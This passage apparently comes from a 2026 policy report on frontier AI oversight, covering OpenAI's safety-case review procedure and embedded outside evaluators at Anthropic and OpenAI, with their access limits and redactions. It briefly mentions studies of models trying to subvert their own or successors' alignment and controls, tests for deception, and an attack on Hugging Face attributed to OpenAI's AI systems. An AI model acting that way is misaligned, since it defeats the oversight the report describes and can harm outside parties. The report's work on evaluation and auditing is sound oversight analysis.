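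This rule is sensible, but it would most restrict claims about biological weapons. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite live tests of whether a model can help with such weapons as an example of evidence that may be too dangerous even for confidential review. A NeurIPS paper that relied on those tests could not claim that a model was below the threshold. The rule would also cover only conference papers, while companies announce most of their findings in system cards and risk reports.

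OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's procedure for checking a safety case. A member of another team looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report with a separate assessment of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the training run. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is sound. If someone finds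 a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

The dissenting report resembles the search for defeaters that Barrett and colleagues recommend, and the pause works like an expiry condition. But the cases cover alignment training, containment and monitoring during a run, so OpenAI would have to extend the procedure to cover claims that a finished model is below a capability threshold. Requiring the dissenter to state an error probability would also help leaders see how far the two teams disagreed.

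### What outside evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators into their offices in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, but with less access and narrower rights to publish.

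Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). But it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could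 not discuss.

The table shows how much readers have to take on METR's word. Having to do so is a real loss compared with the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that pilot, the companies had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report also shows why readers need more than a reviewer's verdict, since METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in the report inadequate.

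OpenAI gives its evaluators narrower tasks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as evaluators. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under.

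Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the programme falls well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

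In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. By early December, OpenAI and Apollo Research disagreed about what they had arranged. In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research accused OpenAI of reducing the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

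Good access lets reviewers check many of the entries in a full claim. They can confirm that the company tested the version it released, compare the reported scores with the raw transcripts, and see whether the company left out unfavourable results. If they can talk freely to staff, they can also ask what evidence the company didn't think to show them. Reviewers inside a company can also study models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI systems, because the problem arose much earlier.

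Access doesn't help reviewers find an ability that no known method can elicit, and their agreement adds little confidence if they use the same tests and elicitation methods as the company. They also can't vouch for areas they weren't asked to review. OpenAI describes its assessments as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so they wouldn't cover a claim that Astra is below the Critical threshold in biology.

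Embedded reviewers could contribute most by measuring the false-negative rate, which is how often a company's evaluators miss a dangerous capability that a model has. An outside team with access to the company's training tools could plant such capabilities in some models, then test the evaluators without telling them which models were altered. The company could not run a convincing trial alone, because its staff would be testing themselves. The evaluators could publish the number of misses without revealing how the models worked.
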